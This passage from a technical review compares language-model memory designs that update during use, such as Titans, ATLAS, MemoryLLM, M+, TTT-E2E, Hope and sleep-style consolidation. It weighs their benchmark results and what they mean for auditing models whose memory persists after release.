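The claim about more than 2 million tokens rests on BABILong, a benchmark in which a model must combine several facts scattered through a very long document. A small MAC model outperformed GPT-4 on it. The MAC model also outperformed a version of Llama 3.1 that had 8 billion weights, about 70 times as many, and could search the document with a retrieval tool. But Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned their model for this benchmark, whereas GPT-4 is a general model. The result shows that a small network can learn to retain the facts that a known task requires, but not that it would retain whatever a user might later ask about.

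The wording of the claims has also changed. The December 2024 abstract called Titans more effective than transformers and gave the 2-million figure. The 2025 NeurIPS abstract by Behrouz and colleagues says only that Titans are effective compared to baselines and can handle larger context windows. Google's December 2025 post repeats the 2-million figure.

### An independent attempt to rebuild it

The original paper promised code, but ten months later none was public. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) of Sapienza University of Rome therefore rebuilt the architecture from the paper's description. They found that the description did not specify whether the model should predict from all chunks or only the last one, how to return to the original length after adding memory vectors and persistent tokens, or whether a MAC block is a complete model or a layer that developers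 can stack. It also omitted the number of attention heads and layers, and how the model encodes token positions. Google's experiments also had not isolated the effect of updating the memory during use.

Their own tests were small. For language, they trained models to fill in hidden words in news articles, using sequences of 128 tokens. A standard model that saw the whole sequence filled in 5.58 per cent of the hidden words correctly. Titans, which read the sequence in chunks of 32 tokens, scored 5.51 per cent with its memory and 5.23 per cent without it. Cutting the text into chunks therefore lowered accuracy, and the memory recovered most of the loss. Removing the persistent tokens made no clear difference, as in Google's test.

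The pattern was similar in film recommendation. On a measure of how high the right film ranks, the established model BERT4Rec scored 0.445, Titans 0.437, and the version with attention alone 0.342. The third task was to forecast electrical transformer temperatures on a standard dataset that Google had also used. The memory alone narrowly beat its two competitors with a mean squared error of 0.487, but Google had reported a lower error of 0.420. Di Nepi and colleagues suggest that their version needs further tuning.

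They reproduced the memory's benefit but did not find that the model was generally better than others. They couldn't check the main claims because their longest sequences had only 512 tokens.

In their last experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues tested learning during use directly by freezing everything except the memory and training it on further news articles through its key-to-value loss. After 50 passes, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and they slowly declined with more training. The researchers suspect that the frozen matrices kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory.

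This result is limited evidence against Titans, because the experiment tested whether many passes over other texts would improve general skill, while Titans normally reads a text once to retain facts from it. The result does bear on the audit claim. If updating only the memory barely changes a model's general abilities, an operator who keeps a memory running for months may get a model with more facts but much the same abilities. A test on one small model can't establish this for large ones.

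Two other projects had mixed results on retrieval. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) trained a very small MAC model on 10 to 50 facts. The model fitted all of them during training but completed only 0 to 40 per cent correctly when prompted. Because the model was so small and the paper promotes a rival system based on exact lookup, the result mainly shows that a low training loss doesn't guarantee recall. *Titan-Llama* (2026) added three-layer memories to the first four layers of an existing Llama model with about a billion weights. It kept the original weights frozen and trained the new modules for next-token prediction. The modules improved the model's recall over long texts, and on some tasks it outperformed full attention. Slow weights can evidently stay frozen if an outer loop has trained the modules to work with them. Some researchers doubt that such networks store key-value pairs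 at all and reinterpret them as a form of linear attention.

### ATLAS

Titans computes each new gradient from the current token alone. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, argue that such a memory learns individual tokens and can miss the passage they belong to. Their replacement, the Omega rule, reduces the error over a window of the last $c$ tokens:

$$\min_{M} \sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t} \gamma_i^{(t)}\, \lVert M(k_i) - v_i \rVert^2$$

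The slow weights compute the factors $\gamma_i^{(t)}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and can exclude irrelevant tokens. With $c = 1$ and momentum, the rule is the same as in Titans.

In the one-number example, a window of two with equal factors gives the loss $(M - 10)^2 + (M - 2)^2$ at the second target. At $M = 2$, the gradient is $-16$, so the program moves $M$ to 3.6 even without momentum. $M$ now moves towards 10 because the error on the first target is measured again, and it would stop at 6, where the loss is lowest. Momentum has no such stopping point, because it repeats an old step whether or not the error remains. In a real memory, the two tokens would usually have different keys, so the network could learn to return both values.

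ATLAS also extends each key with products of its entries, which makes keys easier to tell apart and reduces interference. With products of two entries alone, two unit-length keys that overlapped by 0.6 would overlap by only $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Behrouz and colleagues prove that using products of up to $p$ entries raises the number of independent pairs a matrix memory can store from the order of $d$ to the order of $d^p$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a plain key.

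The third change is the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. ATLAS uses Muon, which rescales each update so that it has about the same strength in every direction it affects. This also discards the update's original overall size, so a larger surprise no longer produces a larger write by itself, and the step size computed by the slow weights matters more.

In models with 1.3 billion weights, ATLAS averaged 57.6 per cent on the common-sense tests, the Titans memory 56.8 and Transformer++ 52.3. On BABILong, ATLAS and Titans performed about equally up to 1 million tokens, but at 10 million Titans declined while ATLAS stayed above 80 per cent. When Behrouz and colleagues reduced the window to a single token in a smaller model, average accuracy fell from 52.8 to 49.3 per cent. Replacing Muon lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and slightly improved perplexity.

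Titans and ATLAS are both worse than attention at looking up details in the text they are given. On six tests of this, ordinary transformers averaged 53.6 per cent, ATLAS 43.7 and Titans 42.3.

### Memorization or training?

Titans changes weights by gradient steps during use, so it meets the usual definition of test-time training. In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues prefer the term "test-time memorization". They point out that the memory stores and retrieves information only within the current context, while the slow weights and the starting state stay fixed after training. Once the operator clears the memory, typically nothing carries over to the next text.

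Nothing in the update rule makes a memory permanent, and the forgetting term can erase any item. Google's post for a general audience gives a different impression, describing surprising input as going into "permanent storage" and new details as entering the model's core knowledge.

If the operator clears the memory after each text, testing a prompt also tests the memory state that the prompt produces, as with Gated DeltaNet. If the operator keeps $M$ and $S$ between conversations, gradient steps accumulate on text that no tester has seen, so "training" becomes the more accurate word.

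## How does MemoryLLM update its memory without training?

MemoryLLM takes no gradient steps during use. To store a text, the program runs the model over it once and keeps some of the resulting activations as new memory vectors. An ordinary model would discard these activations at the end of the conversation. MemoryLLM makes the same number of new vectors for every text, unlike a Titans-style memory, which writes surprising tokens more strongly.

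### Writing and reading

Each of the model's 32 layers has a pool of $N = 7{,}680$ vectors. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, as many as an activation in Llama 2, so the layer can treat it as an extra token before the text. When the model reads a prompt, the slow weights turn every pool vector into a key and a value, and every prompt token can attend to the whole pool.

Writing a text into the pool takes five steps in each layer:

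1. The program takes the last $K = 256$ vectors of the pool and places them in front of the text's activations.
2. The layer processes both together, so the text's tokens can attend to these old vectors.
3. The program copies the last 256 vectors of the output.
4. It deletes 256 randomly chosen vectors from the pool and closes the gaps.
5. It appends the 256 copies at the end.

Only 256 pool vectors take part in a write, so a larger pool doesn't slow writing, but it does slow reading, in proportion to $N$.

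A short text takes up as much room as a long one. If the sentence about Ines has five tokens, the program still deletes 256 vectors to make room for 256 new ones. Five of the new vectors come from the sentence, and the other 251 are reprocessed versions of the old vectors from step 1.

Wang and colleagues also tried scaling down the old pool's vectors and adding the new ones to them, much as a gated fast-weight memory does. This often damaged both old and new knowledge, and sometimes the model couldn't fully recover even the text it had just stored. Random deletion leaves the remaining vectors unchanged.

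### The forgetting curve

Each update deletes $K$ of the $N$ vectors, so a given vector survives one update with probability $1 - K/N$. The program draws afresh each time, so the probability of surviving $t$ updates is

$$P(t) = \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^t$$

With $K = 256$ and $N = 7{,}680$, a vector survives each update with probability $29/30$. On average, 49.1 per cent of a text's vectors remain after 21 updates, and about 36 per cent after 30. After 164 updates, an average of fewer than one of the text's 256 vectors remains in any given layer. At 512 tokens per update, the size used in later experiments, half of a text's vectors disappear within 11,000 tokens of further reading.

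The curve describes vectors, and a fact can last for a longer or shorter time than the vectors that store it. Yan, Mao and Guo (2026) point out in *MemDefrag* that the program chooses which vectors to delete separately in each layer, so a stored text soon has different gaps in different layers. A fact may become unusable while many of its vectors still exist. It may also outlast them, because the model has access to the vectors of one text when it makes those of the next, and some information can carry over. Deleting every vector that came from a text therefore doesn't guarantee that its influence is gone.

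### What the model learns before release

Nothing in Llama 2's original training taught it to pack a text into 256 vectors per layer. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it further on web text, for three days on eight GPUs, always with the aim of predicting the next token. They used three kinds of exercise:

- The model stores the first part of a document and predicts the second. Differentiating through both the write and the whole pool would need too much GPU memory. In half of the cases, the gradient therefore runs through the write but the model can read only the new vectors. In the other half, the model reads the whole pool but the gradient stops before the write.
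- The model stores all but the last segment of a long document, one after another, and predicts the last one.
- The model stores other documents in between, so that it has to use vectors it wrote many updates earlier.

The pool kept changing throughout this training, so the model learned to work with a pool that had already gone through many updates.

What a pool can hold depends on this outer loop. In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) trained MemoryLLM to take an instruction along with each document, such as to learn its contents but refuse questions about countries. They tested it with kinds of instruction not seen in training. On a measure that combines wrongly refusing and wrongly answering, it scored 93.2 out of 100, while the original MemoryLLM scored below 1. It also adopted a document's output format in 67.4 per cent of cases, which the original never did. Nearly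 all the improvement disappeared when they stopped the gradient from reaching the memory write, so the model had mainly learned to write to its memory differently.

A memory pool can therefore affect which requests a model refuses, as well as which facts it knows. This supports the audit claim, because a document stored after release could change a behaviour that testers had measured. But the pool hardly affected refusals in the original MemoryLLM, and testers can check before release whether it does in a given model.

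### Editing facts and reading long documents

Wang and colleagues tested single writes on CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements that a model should adopt. If the new statement is "Angola is in Antarctica", the model should repeat it and recognize it when reworded, but should still place Kenya in Africa. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over 2,000 examples. ROME inserts a fact by changing one matrix of slow weights.

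| Method | New statement | Reworded statement | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM before the write | 15.7 | 17.6 | 82.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 96.9 | 3.6 |
| ROME | 82.6 | 75.2 | 55.8 |
| Statement placed in the prompt | 99.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 |
| MemoryLLM after the write | 98.5 | 82.2 | 57.0 |

MemoryLLM has the best combined score on CounterFact, but adding one false sentence to its pool lowered its accuracy on other facts from 82.1 to 57.0 per cent. Putting the same sentence in a prompt lowered accuracy even more, so the problem isn't specific to the pool, although with the pool it persists into later conversations. On a second benchmark, zsRE, accuracy on other facts did not fall. CounterFact may be harder because its other facts share the original answer of the edited one, as Kenya and Angola do.

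On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, MemoryLLM beat its competitors on four of six question-answering tests. Its scores generally rose as it processed more of each document, up to about 16,000 tokens. The competing models with 7 billion weights ran out of GPU memory at that length, so the comparison there is incomplete.

### Retention and 650,000 updates

To test retention, Wang and colleagues stored a passage, then stored unrelated passages, and asked a question about the first one, taken from the standard collections NaturalQA and SQuAD. Right after storing the passage, the model answered 46 per cent of the NaturalQA questions and 39 per cent of the SQuAD questions. After 20 updates, it still did better than it would have without the passage, but worse than the forgetting curve predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a partly deleted passage may not be enough to produce the exact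 answer.

The MemoryLLM paper also tests whether the model breaks down after very many updates. Its abstract mentions nearly a million, but the experiment it describes ended at 650,000, after three days, with no decline in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues asked only about the most recent passage, so they measured only whether the model could still store and retrieve something new. They did not test whether its other abilities, or its refusals, had stayed the same. The passages were ordinary question-answering material, which they shuffled and repeatedly reused. Because the pool replaces nearly all its vectors within a few hundred updates, it contains mostly recent material after 650,000 updates, just as it does after 1,000. Small errors could still have built up from one update to the next, since every write uses some older vectors, but apparently they didn't.

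### M+ keeps what MemoryLLM deletes

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) adds a long-term store to a version of MemoryLLM built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Each layer's pool in this version has 10,240 vectors. When an update removes 256 of them, the program moves them to the long-term store, which holds up to 150,000 vectors per layer and can be kept in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the GPU.

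A trained retriever selects which stored vectors to bring back. In each layer, one small network makes a short key for each stored vector, and another makes a short query from the current prompt. The program selects the 2,560 vectors whose keys best match the query, sorts them by age and places them beside the pool. During training, the retriever learned to rank vectors from earlier parts of the same document above vectors that were in memory before the document.

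When the long-term store is full, the program deletes the oldest vectors. At 256 vectors per update, filling it takes about 586 updates, or 300,000 tokens. A model with this store can therefore recall material long after MemoryLLM would have forgotten it. Wang, Krotov and colleagues warn that such a model could keep sensitive information longer than intended.

In tests, MemoryLLM lost a passage within 20,000 tokens, while M+ still recalled some passages after more than 160,000. At that point, M+'s retriever found about 30 per cent of the relevant vectors, compared with 3 per cent for random selection. On the shorter LongBench documents, M+ averaged 32.8, compared with 35.8 for plain Llama 3.1 with a 16,000-token window, so reading the text directly still works better when it fits in the window.

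Yan and colleagues got weaker results in an outside test. They stored up to 50 passages of at most 512 tokens each and asked 500 questions from each collection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | NaturalQA, 10 updates | NaturalQA, 50 updates | SQuAD, 10 updates | SQuAD, 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stored passages | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| MemoryLLM, 8 billion weights | 23.4 | 17.4 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
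| M+ | 26.2 | 17.6 | 44.0 | 20.2 |

After 50 updates, or about 25,000 tokens, M+ was only 3 points better on NaturalQA than a model with no stored passages. The original M+ test used 100 questions per collection, all of which another model could answer from the passage. This may explain part of the difference. Yan and colleagues also have an interest in promoting their own rival method. Even so, their results make it doubtful that M+ reliably remembers ordinary facts over 160,000 tokens.

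Yan and colleagues blame random deletion and a mismatch of positions. Attention depends on each token's position, but a vector's position in the pool differs from its position in the original text. Their method keeps the vectors of each passage together and measures, in one middle layer, how much the prompt attends to each passage. It then gives the model only the passages that receive the most attention. With Llama 3.1 and no further training, this raised accuracy on NaturalQA after 50 updates to 43.0 per cent.

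### Cache or weights?

Wang and colleagues call the pool "self-updatable parameters", which would make it a kind of weight. Yan and colleagues class it as latent memory, as distinct from memory in a model's parameters. The 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* defines latent memory as information in a model's internal representations, such as activations and key-value caches, rather than in readable text or dedicated parameters.

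The pool resembles weights in some ways. It has a fixed size, outlasts the text that produced it, and influences the answers of everyone who uses that copy of the model. An operator can distribute it together with the slow weights. If the developer releases the model with the pool left over from training, the pool already contains vectors from the last training texts.

The vectors in MemoryLLM's memory pool are activations, which attention reads as it reads a cache. Each vector comes from a single update and stays unchanged until the program deletes it, whereas many documents adjust the same slow weight. An operator who records the updates can tell which text was being stored when a vector appeared, and can remove that vector without changing the others. Yan and colleagues' method depends on this separation, because it hides all but a few passages from the model for a single prompt.

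The pool is best described as a compressed cache that the operator keeps. Unlike a normal cache, it stores only 256 vectors for up to 512 tokens and then loses some of them at random. The claim that the memory is opaque is weaker for MemoryLLM than for slow weights, because an operator with good records can trace each vector to an update, even if nobody can read the vectors. The case for auditing it is stronger than for a normal cache, because one user's text can affect another user's answers long after the first conversation ends.

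## When does temporary memory become a lasting change to the model?

How long a memory lasts, and for whom, depends on what happens to its numbers when the text ends. There are four possibilities:

- The program resets the memory after each sequence. The sentence about Ines's car can influence the rest of that conversation and nothing else.
- The operator saves the memory for one user. The user can ask about the car next week, but nobody else's answers change.
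- Many users share one memory. A stranger who asks about the car may learn that it is on level four.
- A program merges the contents into the slow weights. There is then no separate memory to delete, and every later copy of the model contains the change.

Gated DeltaNet and Titans normally reset their memory, while MemoryLLM's users share a memory pool. None of these designs includes separate storage for each user, but an operator could add it cheaply. At two bytes per number, the fast weights of the 8-billion-weight Gated DeltaNet hybrid would take up about 4 megabytes per user, and a MemoryLLM pool would take up about 2 gigabytes.

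### Training on the text, then starting over

A program can change a model's ordinary weights during use without making the change permanent. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) describes a method, TTT-E2E, that adds no separate memory module. It keeps training some of the transformer's feedforward networks on the text the user supplies, using the same next-token loss as ordinary training. When the model reads "Ines parked on level four", a gradient step makes "four" more probable after the preceding words. Titans instead trains each memory to return a value for a key.

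The program works through the text in batches of about 1,000 tokens and takes one step per batch. With $b$ tokens in a batch and $\ell_t$ as the loss on token $t$, the step is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Only the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the blocks change. Tandon and colleagues freeze the attention layers because changing them during use made the outer loop unstable. They also give each changing block a second feedforward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release. Attention covers about the last 8,000 tokens, which is enough to keep recent text available until the next step.

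The outer loop prepares the model for these updates. It treats each training text as if a user had supplied it, runs the updates, and adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to lower the resulting loss. In a small trial without this preparation, training during use barely helped.

In a model with 760 million weights, the changing networks contain 88 million numbers, about 12 per cent of the model, compared with 0.03 per cent in the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. The changes do not last, because each new sequence starts from $W_0$ again.

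The largest models had 3 billion weights. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, while Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 fell behind on long texts. TTT-E2E processed a text of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Part of its lead in prediction can't come from memory, since the lead already appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention needs weights that suit every position in a long text, whereas $W_0$ only has to suit the first batch. The main drawback of TTT-E2E is slower training, which took 3.4 times as long as for full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens.

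TTT-E2E did very badly at finding a pass-key hidden in a long text. The table shows the percentage of keys that each 3-billion-weight model found, next to the share of the text that fits in the attention window.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share inside the window | Window alone | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 100 |
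| 64,000 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 100 |
| 128,000 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 99 |

TTT-E2E found the key about as often as the key was inside the window, so the changed weights apparently did not help it find the key. Tandon and colleagues explain that compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant. The method can learn the style and subject of a long document, but it would probably lose a detail such as which level Ines parked on.

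Resetting is optional. Tandon and colleagues point out that people don't reset their minds between tasks, and they cite earlier work in which a robot that kept training on its own video stream improved much more without the reset. They also distinguish a chatbot that its developer fine-tunes every hour for all users from a model that learns within one person's life. An operator could try either with TTT-E2E by skipping the reset. But the outer loop prepared the model for texts of at most 128,000 tokens, so its behaviour after months of updates is unknown.

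### A range of update speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes each part of a model by its update frequency, the number of times it changes per unit of time. An ordinary transformer has nothing between the two extremes. The paper assigns attention an infinite frequency because it adapts to every token, and the feedforward networks a frequency of zero because they never change after training.

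Their "continuum memory system" fills the gap with a chain of feedforward blocks that change at different speeds. Each block has its own chunk length $C$. It collects gradients over $C$ tokens and then applies them all at once:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{last } C \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta; x_t)$$

With chunk lengths of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, a 12,000-token text updates the fastest block twelve times, the middle one twice and the slowest one once. If an update erases something from one block, another block on a different schedule may still contain it.

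Hope combines this chain with a modified Titans module. Small networks that change during use compute the keys, the values, the step size and the forgetting rate. Only the query matrix stays fixed. Each of these networks also generates its own learning target by processing the value again. If the value is 4 and the network currently turns 4 into 5, its target is 5. The same sentence can therefore produce different targets after different conversations.

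Part of Hope's update rule is itself memory state, so testers can examine only its starting values before release. This weakens one argument against the audit claim. Rebuilding the state from the text also becomes less reliable, because a gap early in the record would affect every later write.

Developers don't have to build such a model from scratch. Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights by giving their feedforward networks different update frequencies and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models did better than several other methods at classifying text when new categories kept arriving. The learning rate controls how far the weights in the feedforward networks move from their trained values. Near zero, they hardly move, so this one setting can determine whether the weights are effectively frozen.

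Behrouz and colleagues conclude that there is no clear border between training and use. In their view, training before release is learning from a very large context. This describes the mechanism well but leaves out whether the changes last. TTT-E2E changes a large part of the model every 1,000 tokens and then discards the changes, while a MemoryLLM pool may change only once a day and keep the result. Hope's chain allows changes to be discarded or kept. In one variant, each faster block returns to a learned starting value when its context ends, while the general update formula contains no reset. An auditor can tell from the update frequency whether a block changes after the tests, but also has to know whether the changes carry over to later conversations.

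### Moving memories into new weights

A block that keeps changing eventually overwrites older knowledge because its capacity is limited. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) therefore make new weights available for material that should last. Their model alternates between a wake phase, when it reads input, and a sleep phase, when it receives little or no input.

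A sleep begins when one of the blocks is due for an update, before that update can erase what the block has learned. Each block is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a router that chooses which of them to use. The first stage of sleep, called consolidation, has four steps:

1. The program computes the faster block's update but does not apply it yet.
2. It opens a new expert in the next slower block.
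3. It trains only this expert, until the model with the pending update and the new expert behaves much like the model before the update.
4. It applies the update, clears the temporary experts in the faster block, and switches on the new one.

The new expert is "low-rank", meaning it consists of two thin matrices. If activations have 4,096 numbers, an expert with an inner width of 64 contains $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 64 = 524{,}288$ numbers, about 3 per cent of a full $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix.

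Step 3 is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The old state of the model acts as the teacher and generates texts. The new state learns to match the teacher's probabilities on these texts and on texts it generates itself. It also learns to continue the teacher's texts, with a reward for continuations that are similar to the teacher's in meaning and wording. The program does not reuse the users' original text, so the fact about Ines will probably survive only if it affects the texts that the two states generate.

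The new expert may also be temporary. When its block is due for an update, another sleep moves the expert's contents to an even slower block and clears the expert. Only the slowest block keeps its experts indefinitely. Behrouz and colleagues found that performance fell when they let the slowest block change more often, so a memory that adapts faster also retains less.

In the second stage of sleep, called dreaming, the model generates training texts from material in its context, while the router adds a random expert so that unrelated knowledge can mix. The program selects promising texts by their gradients, plus a few at random. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each selected text and rewards the texts that improve their copy's performance on a test. Someone still has to supply the test and a way of scoring it, although the abstract describes the process as improvement without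 human supervision.

Google Research presented the method in a post on 27 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the post stresses that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by humans. A model can still gain weights under these constraints, because developers can include the extra experts from the beginning and keep them switched off until they are needed during a sleep.

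### What the sleep experiments found

In the first of four settings the post reports, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English, one language after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained. Hope with three consolidation stages performed almost as well as when it learned each language separately, and Search Engine Journal describes the drop as near zero.

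The second setting was BABILong, the test with facts scattered through a very long document. Hope with sleep scored almost perfectly up to 10 million tokens, while Titans' score fell sharply after about 1 million. As in the original Titans experiment, the researchers had fine-tuned the small models for this benchmark. Without fine-tuning, all the models did much worse.

In the third setting, models had to answer questions about passages they could no longer see. The dreaming stage builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a model learned one passage or 200.

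| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming. Consolidation, the stage that turns temporary memory into weights, adds only about 4 points to the original model's score when used alone.

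The fourth setting was mathematics, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The scores are average percentages over 16 attempts at problems from three school competitions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Self-distillation (an existing method) | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| Sleep without new weights | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
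| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |

The new weights improve the scores by about one point. This setting also provides little evidence about memory, because it tests how well the procedure trains a model for mathematics.

The paper also reports a test on visual puzzles, in which sleep scored 80 per cent and SEAL 72.5 per cent. With only eight puzzles and five attempts at each, that is 32 correct attempts against 29.

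The experiments show that a model can move some new knowledge into its weights and keep it while learning more. They don't show what would happen to an assistant that slept regularly after conversations with thousands of people, which would depend partly on how often it slept. With one sleep each night, testers could examine the new weights before anyone used them. But the chunk lengths in the paper suggest a sleep every few thousand tokens, which would be too often to repeat a full audit each time.

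Not every method called sleep makes a lasting change. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), the model rereads its context several times when the attention window is full. These passes update the fast weights of Gated DeltaNet layers, and the program then clears the key-value cache. More passes improved the answers, especially on problems that required many reasoning steps. Lee and colleagues call the fast weights "persistent" because they outlive the cache, but these weights start from zero for each new sequence.

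### What is in use today

The designs differ in how much an operator would have to restore to undo a write:

| Design | When the text ends | What the operator must restore |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, Titans as tested, Lee and colleagues | The memory returns to its starting state | Nothing |
| TTT-E2E | The feedforward networks return to $W_0$ | Nothing |
| Hope | Depends on the variant | The earlier values of every block that changed |
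| MemoryLLM | The pool stays | An earlier copy of the pool |
| Sleep | New experts and updated blocks stay | A copy of the whole model from before the sleep |

Switching off the new expert would not undo all of Sleep's changes, because the program has also updated the faster block, and dreaming may have changed other weights.

Gated DeltaNet is already in released models, but the designs with lasting updates are still research. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Hope as a prototype. In the same article, IBM's Gabe Goodhart explains why companies may hesitate to adopt lasting updates. He says people trust today's models partly because the weights don't change, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Search Engine Journal discusses what would follow "if this design ships", which implies Google had not announced a product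 that uses Sleep.

Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming", but for changes to text files. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that the company published research on 6 November in which its Claude models review their notes between sessions. In one experiment, Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain. Because of this error, it fell off the same ledge three times. While dreaming, Claude compared the note with a log of the game and corrected the error, and it later got past the mountain. The article mentions no change to the weights.

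None of these accounts names a widely used general-purpose model that keeps weight changes from one session to the next. Such a model could still exist, since an operator can update a model without announcing it.

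## Does a network trained during use really work as a memory?

A memory state that an operator keeps for months matters only if the model can retrieve information from it. In the usual account of Titans-style modules, gradient steps store a value under a key, and a query later retrieves it. But in work done at NVIDIA, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that the inner loop is a form of linear attention and does not store and retrieve anything.

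The tests covered two designs with public code, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT trains a small network on keys and values in large chunks. It was tested in a language model with 760 million weights and in a smaller model that generates new views of a scene from photographs. ViTTT applies the same idea to image classification.

### Four results that don't fit a memory

Liu and colleagues gave trained models extra gradient steps during use. The inner loss fell, as expected, but performance got steadily worse on both text and generated views. If the inner loop memorized keys and values, fitting them more closely should have improved performance.

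They also reversed the inner loop's updates by using gradient ascent, which raises the loss and should therefore ruin a memory. They retrained each model from scratch with the reversed updates, and performance hardly changed. Reading the memory with the current token's key instead of its query made just as little difference. The table shows these results and those for two simplified versions explained below.

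| Version | Perplexity on books (lower is better) | Quality of generated views in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |
| Only the last layer changes | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

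Finally, Liu and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of the view-generating model on a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close together. Queries and keys occupied different regions in layer after layer. The memory network learns from keys, so the queries are unlike any input it has trained on. They conclude that the network can't be retrieving information reliably.

### The theorem for one update

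Their alternative explanation starts from a memory network whose last layer is linear, meaning that it only multiplies by a matrix $W$. Call the output of the earlier layers $\phi(x)$, so the whole network computes $\phi(x)\,W$. One update and one reading then go as follows:

1. The earlier layers turn the key $k$ into $\phi_t(k)$.
2. The gradient step adds one product to the last matrix, $W_{t+1} = W_t + \phi_t(k)^\top g$. Here $g$ is the direction in which the output should move, multiplied by the step size.
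3. The same step may also change the earlier layers, from $\phi_t$ to $\phi_{t+1}$.
4. The program reads the memory by running the query $q$ through the updated network:

$$o = \phi_{t+1}(q)\,\big(W_t + \phi_t(k)^\top g\big)$$

Suppose the last layer has two inputs and one output, with $W_t = (1, 0)$, $\phi_t(k) = (1, 2)$ and $g = 3$. The update gives $W_{t+1} = (4, 6)$. If $\phi_{t+1}(q) = (1, 1)$, the output is 10. The old matrix contributes 1, and the update contributes 9, which is $g$ times the dot product of the transformed query and the transformed key. Linear attention weights a value by the dot product of query and key in the same way.

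Each update adds another product, and momentum only changes how strongly each product counts. The theorem holds only if the last layer has no bias (a constant added to the output) and the program takes one gradient step per input. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to memories that learn to return values for keys. This excludes TTT-E2E, whose inner loop trains on next-token prediction. They expect the result to extend to Titans and ATLAS but leave the experiments to future work.

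In their view, the theorem explains all four results. Extra steps during use change the attention operation from the one the slow weights were trained with. Ascent flips the sign of $g$, and retraining compensates for this. Queries and keys needn't look alike, because they pass through different versions of the earlier layers.

The term "linear attention" fits the original version only loosely, because plain linear attention transforms the query with a fixed function. Here $\phi_{t+1}$ depends on everything the memory has read, so the same query can turn into different vectors after different texts. Liu and colleagues therefore tried letting only the last layer change, which fixes $\phi$, and results improved on all three tasks. They then removed the other components one by one until only plain linear attention remained, and perplexity was 0.37 higher than in the original. The simpler versions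 also run faster, because the program can compute the updates in parallel once it no longer rescales the weights after each one. This made the memory layer up to four times as fast and training of the whole model 1.19 times as fast.

One step in the derivation for LaCT is not exact. LaCT processes each update with a method based on Muon, the optimizer in ATLAS, and Liu and colleagues treat the result for a sum of products as the sum of the results for each product. The two can differ. For single numbers, the method keeps only the sign, so $2 - 1$ gives $+1$, but the signs of 2 and $-1$ add up to zero. The Muon-based method, which makes the derivation inexact, also helped the language model most. Removing it raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80.

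### Linear attention can be a memory

The theorem wouldn't rule out storage even if it held exactly for every design. A sum of key-value products returns its values, with some interference, as the fast-weight examples showed. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) describes linear attention itself as a sum of outer-product memories. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) treats linear attention, DeltaNet and ordinary attention as methods that memorize earlier tokens and retrieve from them, but differ in how they fit keys to values.

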